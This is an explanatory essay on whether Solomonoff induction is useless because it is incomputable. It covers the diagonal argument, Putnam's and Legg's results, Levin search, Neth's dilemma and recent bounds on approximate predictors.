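# Is Solomonoff induction useless because it is incomputable?

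## What Solomonoff induction is, and the case for dismissing it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a stream of data will continue. It combines the forecasts of every explanation of the data that a computer program can express, giving more weight to shorter explanations. Its inventor, Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), was an American researcher who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he first published the idea in a technical report in February 1960. He published two fuller papers in 1964, and around 1970 the mathematician Leonid Levin gave the theory a rigorous form.

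The method has a strong guarantee of accuracy. It is also incomputable, meaning that no program can produce its exact answers in every case, however much time and memory it has. Many people conclude from this that the theory has no practical use. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what the method computes and where the computation fails.

### Predicting one bit at a time

A predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones and, before each new bit, states a probability that the bit will be 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes this as the basic problem of inductive learning. Restricting the data to bits loses little generality, since any data a computer can store is a string of bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven as questions about how a sequence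 continues.

In Solomonoff induction, an explanation is a program for a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other computing machine when given the right instructions. The British mathematician Alan Turing described a simple one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one too, apart from its finite memory. To apply Solomonoff induction, one first picks a universal computer or programming language, called the reference machine, and measures the length of every explanation in bits on that machine. Choosing a different reference machine changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between the two machines.

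Turing also proved that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. This limit, known as the halting problem, causes all the difficulties discussed below.

### The weighted sum

Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* (2010), defines the method with a thought experiment. Feed the reference machine random bits, as if a coin were writing its program. The chance that its output begins with a given string x is the algorithmic probability (ALP) of x. Since a coin produces any particular 15-bit program with probability 2^(-15), the chance is a sum over programs:

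ALP(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program includes only the bits up to the last one it needs to print x, so padding a program with extra bits does not add spurious entries. Solomonoff induction forecasts the next bit by comparing the algorithmic probability of x followed by 1 with that of x followed by 0.

In an equivalent version that is easier to work with, the explanations are models that assign probabilities. Each model's weight is 2^(-length) times the probability it assigned to the data seen so far, and the forecast is the weighted average of all the models' forecasts. Here "length" means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program on the reference machine that describes the model. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. In their reading, the penalty on length expresses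 Occam's preference for simple theories, and giving every computable model a nonzero weight follows Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits.

Suppose the data are 100 alternating bits (010101...) and there are two models, with lengths assumed for illustration. A fair-coin model takes 5 bits to describe and gives each new bit a probability of one half. A model with the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes 15 bits and predicts every bit with certainty. A model's weight can be expressed in bits as its length plus one bit for every halving of the probability it gave to the data, with fewer bits meaning more weight.

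| Bits seen | Cost of the fair-coin model | Cost of the alternation model | Heavier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | fair coin, by 2^10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | equal |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | alternation, by 2^10 |
| 100 | 105 | 15 | alternation, by 2^90 |

The coin model starts with about a thousand times the weight of the alternation model because it is simpler. Each bit then halves the coin model's weight and leaves the alternation model's unchanged. After a hundred bits, the alternation model has 2^90 (roughly 10^27) times the weight of the coin model, so the forecast for the next bit is nearly certain.

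The full sum gives slightly less extreme probabilities than these two models suggest, because it also contains programs such as "alternate for 100 bits, then print only zeros". These fit the data perfectly and are longer only by the bits needed to state the number 100 and the change of rule. One odd consequence, which Rathmanner and Hutter accept, is that after an unbroken run of ones, the method gives a slightly higher probability to a zero if the run is exactly 1,000,000 long than if it is 982,093 long, because a short program can specify the round number.

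### What the theory guarantees

Solomonoff proved the main result in 1978. Suppose that the data come from a computable source, meaning a process, deterministic or random, whose probabilities some program can calculate. Let k be the Kolmogorov complexity of that source. The error at each step is the difference between the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most (k ln 2)/2, or about 0.35k.

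The bound is about 5.2 for the 15-bit alternation source and about 347 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so in the second case the expected number of misses at least that large is at most about 35,000, however long the sequence runs. The errors therefore have to shrink toward zero. A predictor whose errors do this on data from every computable source is called complete.

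The proof starts from the fact that the true source is one of the models in the sum, with a weight of at least 2^(-k). No other term is negative, so the sum always gives the data at least 2^(-k) times the probability that the true source gave them. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, Solomonoff induction's score is therefore never more than k bits worse than the true source's. Sterkenburg derives this kind of bound for mixtures in general and shows that it holds for every sequence, not just on average. A standard inequality then converts the k bits into the bound on squared errors. The argument requires the true source to be in the sum, which becomes important when programs are left out.

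### Why no program can compute the sum

Calculating the sum exactly would require a complete list of the programs whose output begins with the data. Running a program often settles whether it belongs on the list, because it prints either the data or something else. But some programs will still be running without having printed anything, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell which of them will eventually print the data.

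An algorithm can still approximate the answer from below. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each more and more time, and adds 2^(-length) to a total whenever one prints the data. The total never falls and approaches the true value, but the procedure doesn't show how far the total still has to go. Quantities that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable.

In the example of the alternating bits, suppose the search has found the 15-bit alternation program, while an 8-bit program has run for a year without printing anything. If the 8-bit program then prints the same 100 bits followed by a break in the pattern, it enters the sum with 128 (2^7) times the weight of the alternation program, and the forecast switches to predicting the break. The forecast is a ratio of two slowly rising totals, so it can move away from the right value as well as towards it. It is limit-computable,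 meaning that the estimates eventually converge but may get worse along the way.

Incomputability is a more serious obstacle than needing too much computation. Playing perfect chess by exhaustive search is infeasible, since there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, but the search is finite and a big enough machine would finish it. Rathmanner and Hutter use chess to defend Solomonoff induction, arguing that the difference is small in practice because people have to approximate in both cases. They concede, though, that useful approximations may be more likely for problems that are computable but infeasible.

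### The dismissal, taken apart

A critic can make a good case for dismissing Solomonoff induction. The full sum predicts very well, but nobody can compute it. A usable program can examine only a limited set of explanations for a limited time, and the 1978 theorem does not cover such a program, because the true source may lie outside the set. The user cannot measure the resulting loss either, because no one can calculate how much of the sum is missing. Raising the limits does not solve the problem. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters, and a computer testing 10^18 of them every second would need some 80,000 years to test them all. The theory is also a poor practical guide, since applying it directly would mean trying every program and favouring the short ones, and much of the skill in building learning systems lies in avoiding such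 exhaustive search.

The case for dismissing Solomonoff induction conflates three claims: that nobody can run it, that its approximations lack its strengths, and that it gives no guidance to people who build or study learning systems. A reader can accept one and reject another. For example, no engineer can build the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, but engineers still use its theory to calculate the most work they could get from a real one.

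Nobody disputes that Solomonoff induction cannot be run exactly. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls it a "gold standard for learning" and incomputable in the same sentence, then works out precisely how incomputable its variants are.

Even advocates of Solomonoff induction acknowledge that its approximations are limited. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that it solves the problem of induction, yet they describe the existing approximations as "either infeasible or fairly crude or limited". Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), reports that practical relatives of the method, which choose whichever model compresses the data best, are only as general as their compression techniques and need significantly more data than the ideal would. These assessments of the approximations available at the time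 show that the theory's strengths do not carry over automatically, but leave open how much of them a better approximation could keep.

Legg also provides the most serious support for the claim about guidance. Legg, then at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland, considers the suggestion that the ideal might at least lead researchers to general and powerful theories that a computer can run. He proves that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that such a predictor works. A short, elegant, computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction therefore does not exist. This seriously weakens the hope that the ideal would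 lead researchers to one, but it also counts against the charge that the theory teaches nothing. Legg measures predictors by Kolmogorov complexity, the measure the theory itself uses, and his finding that a very general predictor has to be a complicated program is a piece of guidance.

### Who makes the case

Many people who work on the theory complain that it is incomputable. Legg calls this the "critical flaw" and says that because of it the model "cannot be used in practice". Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) name it as the main drawback in *Algorithmic probability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, and write that the method would in some sense be the perfect prediction algorithm, "if only it were computable". Rathmanner and Hutter call it "the most significant drawback". None of these authors calls the theory useless, and most have spent years developing it.

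Solomonoff believed that the incomputability objection had done practical damage. In the abstract of a 2003 talk, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he wrote that incomputability had "sharply limited" the theory's "adoption by the machine learning community". He had a stake in the theory, and others explain its neglect differently. Rathmanner and Hutter blame how much technical knowledge the theory requires. Grace Solomonoff, his widow, recalls students who fell asleep in his lectures or slipped out by a side door, and a field that for decades preferred logic to probability of any kind. Incomputability probably put some people off, but the low uptake is weak evidence that researchers had weighed the theory and found it useless. Interest has also revived somewhat. Sterkenburg, who criticizes the theory's claims as an ideal for machine learning, notes that researchers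 now regularly bring it into attempts to understand deep learning.

Commenters on internet forums go further than the published authors. Some dismiss every computable version as brute-force search on a hopeless scale, or say that a working system approximates Solomonoff induction only in an empty sense. But some who object to the computing power required concede that the idea may clarify what learning from evidence involves.

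It is hard to find named authors who argue in print that an incomputable method is useless. The claim appears mostly in the work of people responding to it. Solomonoff describes a "common misconception" that algorithmic probability (ALP) is "little more than an interesting theoretical model with no direct practical application", but doesn't say who holds it. He reports that the usual question is "What good is it if you can't compute it?"

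## Solomonoff's reply: no computable method can find every pattern

Solomonoff gave much the same answer to that question from the 1980s until his death. He argued that the supposed defect is unavoidable, because any predictor that can find every computable pattern has to be incomputable. He also argued that approximations to the exact probabilities are good enough for practical prediction. He made both claims in 1986, in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. In the abstract of a 1997 paper, he repeated that "any device as accurate as ALP [algorithmic probability] must necessarily be incomputable" and named his computable approximations resource-bounded probability.

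Solomonoff defended incomputability in bolder terms over the years, though the mathematics stayed the same. In a 2003 lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he called it "not a Bug but a Feature". In a 2009 book chapter, *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications*, he called it "necessary", which he could prove, and "desirable". In the 2010 paper, he called the situation "Win, Win".

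### A sequence that defeats any computable predictor

Solomonoff's proof is a few lines long and resembles Turing's proof about halting. He takes the supposedly perfect machine and does the opposite of what it predicts.

A computable predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and calculates a probability that the next one will be 1. Given any such predictor, we can build an infinite sequence of bits, one at a time. If the predictor's probability for a 1 is below one half, we make the next bit a 1. If it is one half or more, we make the next bit a 0. The predictor then reads that bit, and we choose the following one by the same rule.

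The predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that comes next. Its error is therefore at least 1/2 at every step, and its total squared error after n bits is at least n/4. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and, at each step, printing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A complete predictor's errors would approach zero on such a sequence, so this predictor is not complete. The same construction works against every computable predictor, so no computable predictor is complete.

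Laplace's rule is a good example of a method that the recipe defeats. It estimates the chance of a 1 as (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2), which works well for a biased coin. After 70 ones in 100 tosses, it gives 71/102, or about 0.70. The recipe produces the following bits when applied to this rule.

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
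| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 4/7 |

The counts are level before every odd-numbered bit, so the rule assigns 0 a probability of one half, and the next bit is 0. Before every even-numbered bit the zeros lead by one, so the rule assigns 0 the higher probability, and the next bit is 1. The result is 010101..., an obvious pattern. After 1,000 bits the rule's total squared error is about 252, slightly worse than the 250 of a predictor that ignores the data and always assigns one half. If a program for this sequence takes 20 bits (an assumed and rather generous figure), the convergence theorem keeps Solomonoff induction's total squared error below about 7, however long the sequence runs.

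Laplace's rule can quickly learn to predict alternation if it is modified to keep separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. But the modified rule is still computable, and the recipe now produces 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. The modified rule does no better on this sequence than the original did on 010101... Counting longer contexts would fix that, but the recipe would then produce another sequence that the new rule predicts badly.

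A program cannot follow this recipe against Solomonoff induction, because each step requires knowing whether the predictor's probability is below one half, and no program can reliably determine that. Solomonoff concludes that his method's error goes to zero on "any finitely describable sequence", which is slightly too broad. The sequence that always goes against Solomonoff induction exists and has a finite description, but no program can print it. Completeness covers only data from computable sources. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg points out that the diagonal argument also shows that no limit-computable predictor can learn every limit-computable sequence.

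### The same theorem as an objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a version of the argument in 1963, the year before Solomonoff's two main papers, and drew the opposite conclusion. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the two demands Putnam made of such a formula. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability of the pattern's next instance should at some point rise above one half and stay there. Second, it should be possible to compute how many more confirming observations would raise that probability above one half.

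No formula can meet both demands. To show this for any given formula, we can compute how many zeros in a row will make it predict another zero, write that many, and then add a 1. We then compute how long the next run of zeros must be and do the same again. The resulting sequence is computable, but the formula wrongly predicts a zero after every run. Putnam's second demand is weaker than full computability, so his theorem rules out slightly more than Solomonoff's does. Solomonoff induction meets the first demand but not the second.

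For Putnam this was "an argument against the existence" of a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He thought ordinary scientific method escaped the problem, because scientists can keep a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and predict with the first one that fits the data. This method does find any true computable hypothesis, provided somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that a stream of proposals sure to include every computable pattern would itself be incomputable, because no program can list all those patterns without also listing programs that get stuck. Putnam's scientist is therefore in the same position as Carnap's formula, except that the incomputable part is now the source of the hypotheses. This reply seems right. The theorem still holds, but Putnam's reason for treating it as a special problem for formal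 methods does not.

The use of the theorem as a defence is also older than Solomonoff's papers on the subject. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka remarked in 1965 that an optimal inductive strategy, if there were one, could not be computable. The statistician Philip Dawid returned to the argument in 1985 in a comment titled *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, which Legg cites. Dawid was concerned with calibration, which requires that it rain on about 70 per cent of the days when a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. If it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below one half, no forecaster can be calibrated.

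### Settling for less than every pattern

A user might be content with a predictor that learns all patterns up to some level of complexity. Legg examined this possibility in 2006, and *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) sets out most of the proofs. In this work, a predictor names a definite next bit and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Letting the predictor randomise does not help, because the recipe can always choose the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

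Such predictors exist for every level n. One such predictor stores a single number, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. For each prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits until that many of them have printed far enough, then follows the first one, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. Because the predictor can use the stored number to determine when to stop waiting, it doesn't have to solve the halting problem. But the number takes about n bits to write down, and no general procedure can find it.

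The diagonal recipe explains Legg's finding that a much shorter predictor would not work. The program that defeats a predictor contains that predictor plus a few instructions to output the opposite of each prediction, so the defeating sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be about n or more.

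The limit on proof follows because, for large n, a predictor that learns everything up to level n has no short description. A short program could search through all mathematical proofs for one showing that some predictor learns everything up to level n, and then print that predictor. The program needs only fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. If the search succeeded for large n, the program would be a short description of the predictor, which is a contradiction. So for large enough n no such proof exists, even though the predictors do. Legg and colleagues estimate that, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, this limit takes effect at around n = 1,000 bits, equivalent to about 125 characters of text.

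A simple program can still predict some very complicated data. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros. The theorems concern predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and predicting real data may be much easier than that.

Incompleteness may take a long time to hurt a computable predictor. If a predictor takes 10 million bits to describe, the source that defeats it may be just as complex. For a source of that size, the convergence theorem allows Solomonoff induction a total squared error of about 3.5 million. The computable predictor's squared error is at least a quarter at every step, so it is sure to exceed that total only after about 14 million bits of data. For a 20-bit source, it is sure to exceed the corresponding total after 28 bits. Completeness therefore guarantees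 an early advantage when the computable predictor misses a simple pattern, as Laplace's rule did, but only a very late one when the predictor is large and the patterns it misses are complex.

### Working without the exact answer

In the practical half of his reply, Solomonoff sensibly observes that forecasters want to know how accurate their next predictions will be, and seldom care for its own sake how far their approximation is from the ideal. In the 2009 chapter, he says practical prediction requires an estimate of future error, a way to compare models, and a way to search for them.

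Solomonoff recommends estimating future error by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. He adds that someone who fixes the approximation before seeing any data can use all of the data as a test. Cross-validation measures accuracy only on data like those already collected. If an undiscovered short program prints 100 alternating bits and then breaks the pattern, testing on some of the first 100 bits will not reveal the break. Every forecasting method has this weakness, and Solomonoff claims that his is no worse off than the others. He also claims that it usually allows better estimates of future error, because weighing a model's length against its fit avoids models that are too complex or too simple for the data.

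Once models have been found, they are easy to compare by the same count of bits that favoured alternation over the fair coin. Solomonoff says that we therefore always know which of two approximations is better, and by how much. This is true if we judge them by the total weight of the programs found so far, which can only rise towards the ideal sum. But adding a program can still make the forecast worse.

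To find models, Solomonoff used a search procedure that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It assigns each candidate program a probability p, such as 2^(-length). It starts with a small time limit T and runs each candidate for at most p × T, so more probable programs get more time. If none passes the test, it doubles T and starts again. A program that never finishes uses only its own share of each round, so it cannot stall the search. If a successful program has probability p and takes time t to run and check, the whole search takes at most 2t/p, according to Solomonoff.

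With tests lasting a microsecond each, the search takes about two seconds for a 20-bit program and about 73,000 years for a 60-bit one. Solomonoff wrote in a 2002 abstract that the plain version is practical only for very small problems. He proposed learning from easy problems first, by compressing their solutions and giving higher probability to the building blocks that recur in them. In his example, a solution with a probability of 10^(-16) takes over 300 years to find. Halving its code length raises the probability to 10^(-8) and cuts the search to under two minutes. The arithmetic is correct, but he guessed the factor of two from how well existing programs compressed text and code, and he had no working system that had achieved it.

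Solomonoff also proved in 1986 that the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method, provided that the probabilities already contain everything known about the problem. He warned against reading this as a solution to most of artificial intelligence. The hard part is getting the knowledge into the probabilities, which the theorem assumes has already been done.

### The square root of 2 and the travelling salesman

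Solomonoff used two comparisons to make approximation seem ordinary. The ancient Greeks discovered that no fraction equals the square root of 2, and builders went on using fractions that were close enough. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With many cities, nobody can check every route, so people settle for a good one.

The square root of 2 is a poor example of something incomputable, because a short program can compute it to as many correct digits as anyone wants. Since 1.41² is 1.9881 and 1.42² is 2.0164, the root lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so an answer of 1.41 is wrong by less than 0.01. Solomonoff concedes that for his own approximations "we cannot ever know a useful upper bound" on the error. This concession is larger than he makes it sound. If a program could produce upper bounds that closed in on the true sum, we could combine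 them with the running total, which rises towards the sum from below, and compute the sum to any accuracy. The sum is incomputable, so no such program exists.

Solomonoff thought the travelling salesman problem was a closer match. He wrote that in both cases we "never know how far we are from the theoretically best". This is wrong for the salesman, because the number of routes is finite and a long enough search would find the shortest. We can also quickly bound the shortest route's length without that search. Removing one leg from any round trip leaves a network that connects all the cities, so the trip must be at least as long as the shortest such network, which a computer can find easily. If that network is 100 km long and the salesman's route is 110 km, his route is at most 10 per cent longer than the best. No comparable method is available for algorithmic probability.

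Solomonoff's reply still supports a modest claim, that it can be reasonable to act on the best answer found so far without knowing how good the best possible answer is. Scientists do this with theories all the time. No one can rule out that a longer search would find a better explanation, so Solomonoff cheerfully concluded that no theory can be certified as the "Final Theory" and discovery never has to end.

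### Is incomputability desirable?

The diagonal proof shows that every complete predictor is incomputable, but not that incomputability is good or that every incomputable predictor is complete. Suppose we number all programs and define a predictor that gives the nth bit a 0.9 chance of being 1 if the nth program halts, and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. Calculating these forecasts would mean solving the halting problem, so the predictor is incomputable. But it ignores the data, and on alternating bits its error never falls below 0.1, so it isn't complete.

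The proof also does not single out Solomonoff's method. He described algorithmic probability as the only complete method known, but Sterkenburg notes that a plain weighted average over all computable probability models is also complete and also incomputable. Solomonoff had proposed such an average in 1964 and remarked that it could not be computed.

Solomonoff's 2009 chapter gives his most careful account of what he meant by "desirable". Because the approximations approach the ideal, a user who keeps searching will eventually get errors as small as possible. The desirable thing is this assurance, which no computable method can offer. If one could, everyone would prefer it, presumably including Solomonoff. Calling incomputability desirable makes sense as a reply to people who treated it as a design mistake, but it overstates the case as a description of the mathematics.

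Whether to accept an incomputable method depends on how much one wants completeness, and Carnap did not want it. Putnam had complained that Carnap's methods could never learn a law such as "the prime-numbered objects are red". He argued that existing scientific methods could establish that law if it were true, so a theory of those methods had to allow for it. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that it was enough to learn laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam's argument is stronger, since people do notice patterns of that kind. But his example only requires a predictor that can recognise primes, which a computable one can do. Only someone who wants to find every computable pattern, however complex, has to accept an incomputable method.

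## Do approximations keep the guarantee?

Any approximation that a computer can run is a computable predictor, so Solomonoff's own diagonal proof applies to it. Each such approximation predicts some computable sequence wrongly at every step, and is therefore not complete.

Solomonoff could fairly answer that every rival method is incomplete too. A neural network, a standard statistical model and a time-limited search over programs are all computable, and no computable method is complete, so incompleteness does not count against the search in particular. But completeness then cannot be a reason to choose the search over the other methods, and anyone who recommends an approximation to Solomonoff induction needs a different reason.

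One reason to consider many explanations is that adding another to a weighted average does little harm to its predictions. Suppose a forecaster adds a new model to a mixture with a weight of 1/1024 and scales down the other weights to make room. If the new model is useless, the mixture loses at most 0.0014 bits of logarithmic score in total, however much data arrives. If the new model is right, the mixture's total score stays within 10 bits of the model's own. This argument holds even if the forecaster's models miss some patterns. The main drawback is computing time, because the forecaster has to run every added model.

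### Approaching the sum but not the forecast

The algorithmic probability of a string is lower semicomputable, but the forecasts are only limit-computable, so estimates of them can get worse before they converge. Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure can converge to the forecasts through estimates that never fall, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof.

The proof adapts Putnam's construction, with the zeros and ones swapped. Suppose a program could approach each of Solomonoff induction's forecasts from below, through estimates that never fall. We write ones until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen because Solomonoff induction learns to predict an endless run of ones. The true forecast is at least as high as the estimate, so it also exceeds one half. We then write a 0 and start again. A program can generate this whole sequence, yet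 Solomonoff induction gives 1 a probability above one half just before every 0. This contradicts its completeness, so the supposed program cannot exist.

The construction does not work with limit-computable estimates, because an estimate above one half might later drop below it, so we would never know when to write the 0.

Leike and Hutter compare a program that computes something in the limit to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer, without knowing how good that answer is. They treat limit-computability as a minimum requirement because they regard an ideal theory's answers as useless if an ordinary computer cannot approach them even in this weak way.

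Solomonoff induction meets this requirement, but a natural variant does not. The variant's sum excludes programs that print a finite string and then nothing more, which seems reasonable because the data are supposed to go on forever. Leike and Hutter show that on some reference machines, no program can produce estimates that converge to the resulting probabilities.

### Deciding when to stop

Sterkenburg argues that limit-computability is worth less than it seems. A forecaster has to announce a probability before the next bit arrives, so must stop refining the estimate by then. If a program can apply the forecaster's stopping rule, the rule and the estimates together form a computable predictor, which the diagonal recipe defeats. If no program can apply the rule, it is hard to see how the forecaster could follow it.

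The same is true of cautious rules. A forecaster might wait until the estimate has moved by less than 0.001 over the last billion steps, or allow a million times more computation for each new bit than for the one before, but a program could still apply either rule.

This argument shows that Solomonoff's assurance to people who keep searching holds only if they can work on a single forecast forever. His approximations converge to the ideal forecast if the data stay fixed and the computing time grows without limit. In real prediction, however, the data grow too, and each forecast has a deadline. No computable schedule of deadlines, however generous, makes the errors shrink to zero on every computable source.

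### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that one standard defence of the theory, concerning incomputability, is incompatible with another, concerning the choice of reference machine.

For any two reference machines, the lengths they assign to an explanation differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like, depending on the machines. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, "print zeros for ever" might take 15 bits and "print ten zeros, then ones for ever" might take 25. Based on these two programs alone, the odds that the next bit is a 0 are about 1,000 to 1. A machine with the second program built in as a basic instruction could reverse the lengths, and the odds would then be about 1,000 to 1 for a 1. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour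 "grue", which describes things that are green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. The theory gives no reason to prefer the ordinary machine.

Neth's argument has five steps:

1. Defenders answer the problem of the reference machine by pointing to the long run. Versions of Solomonoff induction based on different machines all give some weight to the same explanations. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the forecasts of such predictors converge, with probability 1, as data accumulate.
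2. Defenders answer the problem of incomputability by recommending computable approximations.
3. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives a probability of zero to some infinite computable sequence.
4. Two approximations may rule out different sequences in this way, and the 1962 theorem then no longer guarantees that they converge.
5. They may therefore disagree for ever, so a defender cannot rely on both answers at once.

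A simple case shows how step 4 can happen. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives n zeros in a row a probability of 2^(-n), so it gives an endless run of zeros a probability of zero. Another computable predictor might give the endless run a probability of one half from the start. After a billion zeros, the coin predictor still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while the other gives it a probability close to one. Neth also cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one predictor gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement.

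Defenders who rely on approximation therefore have to justify both their choice of reference machine and their method of approximation directly. Those who rely on convergence are left with a theory that Neth calls "essentially uncomputable and therefore useless as a guide to scientific inference". This is close to the popular dismissal, but Neth applies it only to this side of the dilemma.

Neth considers two responses. One is to accept only approximations that rule out the same things, since these would converge. Neth objects that this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the theory was designed to avoid such assumptions. The objection is fair against anyone who claims to have a universal method. It matters much less to a practitioner, because every computable predictor makes some such assumption. Two forecasters who average over the same list of models with different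 weights will still come to agree on data from any model on the list.

An anonymous referee suggested the other way out of the dilemma, which is for a defender to adopt the ideal probabilities as their own and use the approximations only to calculate them. Neth doubts that anyone can do this because, plausibly, a physical agent can represent and act on only computable probabilities. The stopping argument supports Neth, since any rule the defender uses to produce numbers will be either computable or impossible to follow. No defender seems to have published a detailed reply to the dilemma, and Sterkenburg restates it without objecting.

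The dilemma refutes the claim that a usable version of the theory can be universal and free of arbitrary choices. The argument that the theory is therefore useless is weaker, because it rests only on what happens in the infinite long run. An approximation might forecast almost as well as the ideal for as long as anyone uses it.

### How much a small error can cost

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much accuracy an approximation can lose. They consider data from a source chosen at random, using the weights in the ideal mixture as probabilities, so that simple sources come up more often. The ideal predictor and the approximation both receive logarithmic scores on this data. The distance between them, η (eta), is the number of bits by which the approximation does worse on average, added up over the whole sequence. Training a neural network on the outputs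 of random programs aims to reduce this same quantity.

If the distance is at most η, the approximation's total squared error on a source of complexity K is at most of order K + η × 2^K. The K comes from the ideal's own bound, and the rest is the price of approximating. Li and Teng also prove that this price is sometimes paid in full. For infinitely many sources, some predictor within distance η has an error of that order. Averaged over all sources, however, the excess error is only of order η. With η = 0.01, and leaving constants aside, the worst cases look like this:

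| Complexity of the source (K) | Approximate weight in the mixture | Ideal's error | Extra error from approximating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a thousand | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 20 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 30 | 10 million |

The average extra error over all sources is about 0.01.

Li and Teng show how this can happen by constructing a bad predictor. Suppose a source prints a particular irregular opening and then zeros for ever, and the ideal mixture gives that opening a probability of one in a billion. The bad predictor matches the ideal one except that, after this opening, it gives 50–50 forecasts for the next ten million bits. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit to the distance when the opening occurs, but the opening occurs only once in a billion random draws from the mixture, so the alteration adds at most 0.01 bits overall. On the source itself the opening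 always occurs, and the bad predictor then gives each of the next ten million zeros a probability of only one half.

The average remains small because all sources share a single allowance of η. A predictor that uses the whole allowance on one rare opening must match the ideal almost everywhere else.

Li and Teng designed this failure, so it is not evidence that trained systems fail the same way. It does show that a good average score cannot rule such failures out. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that computable predictors can fail this way too. For infinitely many sources, a finite table of probabilities can incur a penalty of the same order by some finite point in the sequence. Suwandi also extends the result to agents whose actions affect what they observe. If an agent always takes an action that appeared in only one training episode in 100, the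 penalty can be 100 times larger.

Li and Teng's results also suggest that training more on the rare sources that matter would help. If a tenth of the training sequences come from a chosen family of sources, the average excess error on that family is at most of order log(10) + 10η, or about 3.4 for η = 0.01. This holds however rare the family was under the original weights. But someone has to choose the family, and the universal mixture was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

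The same analysis partly answers Neth on the choice of reference machine. Suppose the length of any explanation differs by at most c bits between two machines. If we train a predictor for one machine and average its results using the other machine's weights, the excess error is at most of order c + 4^c × η. With η = 0.01, this is about 15 for c = 5 and about 11 billion for c = 20. The choice between very similar machines therefore matters little on average. But a program that translates between two real programming languages usually takes thousands of bits, so the bound is too large to show that the choice between them matters little.

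### Finite horizons and narrower classes

All of these bounds assume that the approximation's distance from the ideal never exceeds η. No computable predictor can satisfy that condition forever if the ideal is the full universal mixture. By Li and Teng's theorem, a predictor that did would have finite total error on every computable source. But the diagonal recipe produces a computable source on which the predictor's error is at least one half at every step.

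Li and Teng do not draw this conclusion. When they analyse predictors trained on a finite number of examples, they assume the training and test sequences have the same length, and they leave longer test sequences as an open problem.

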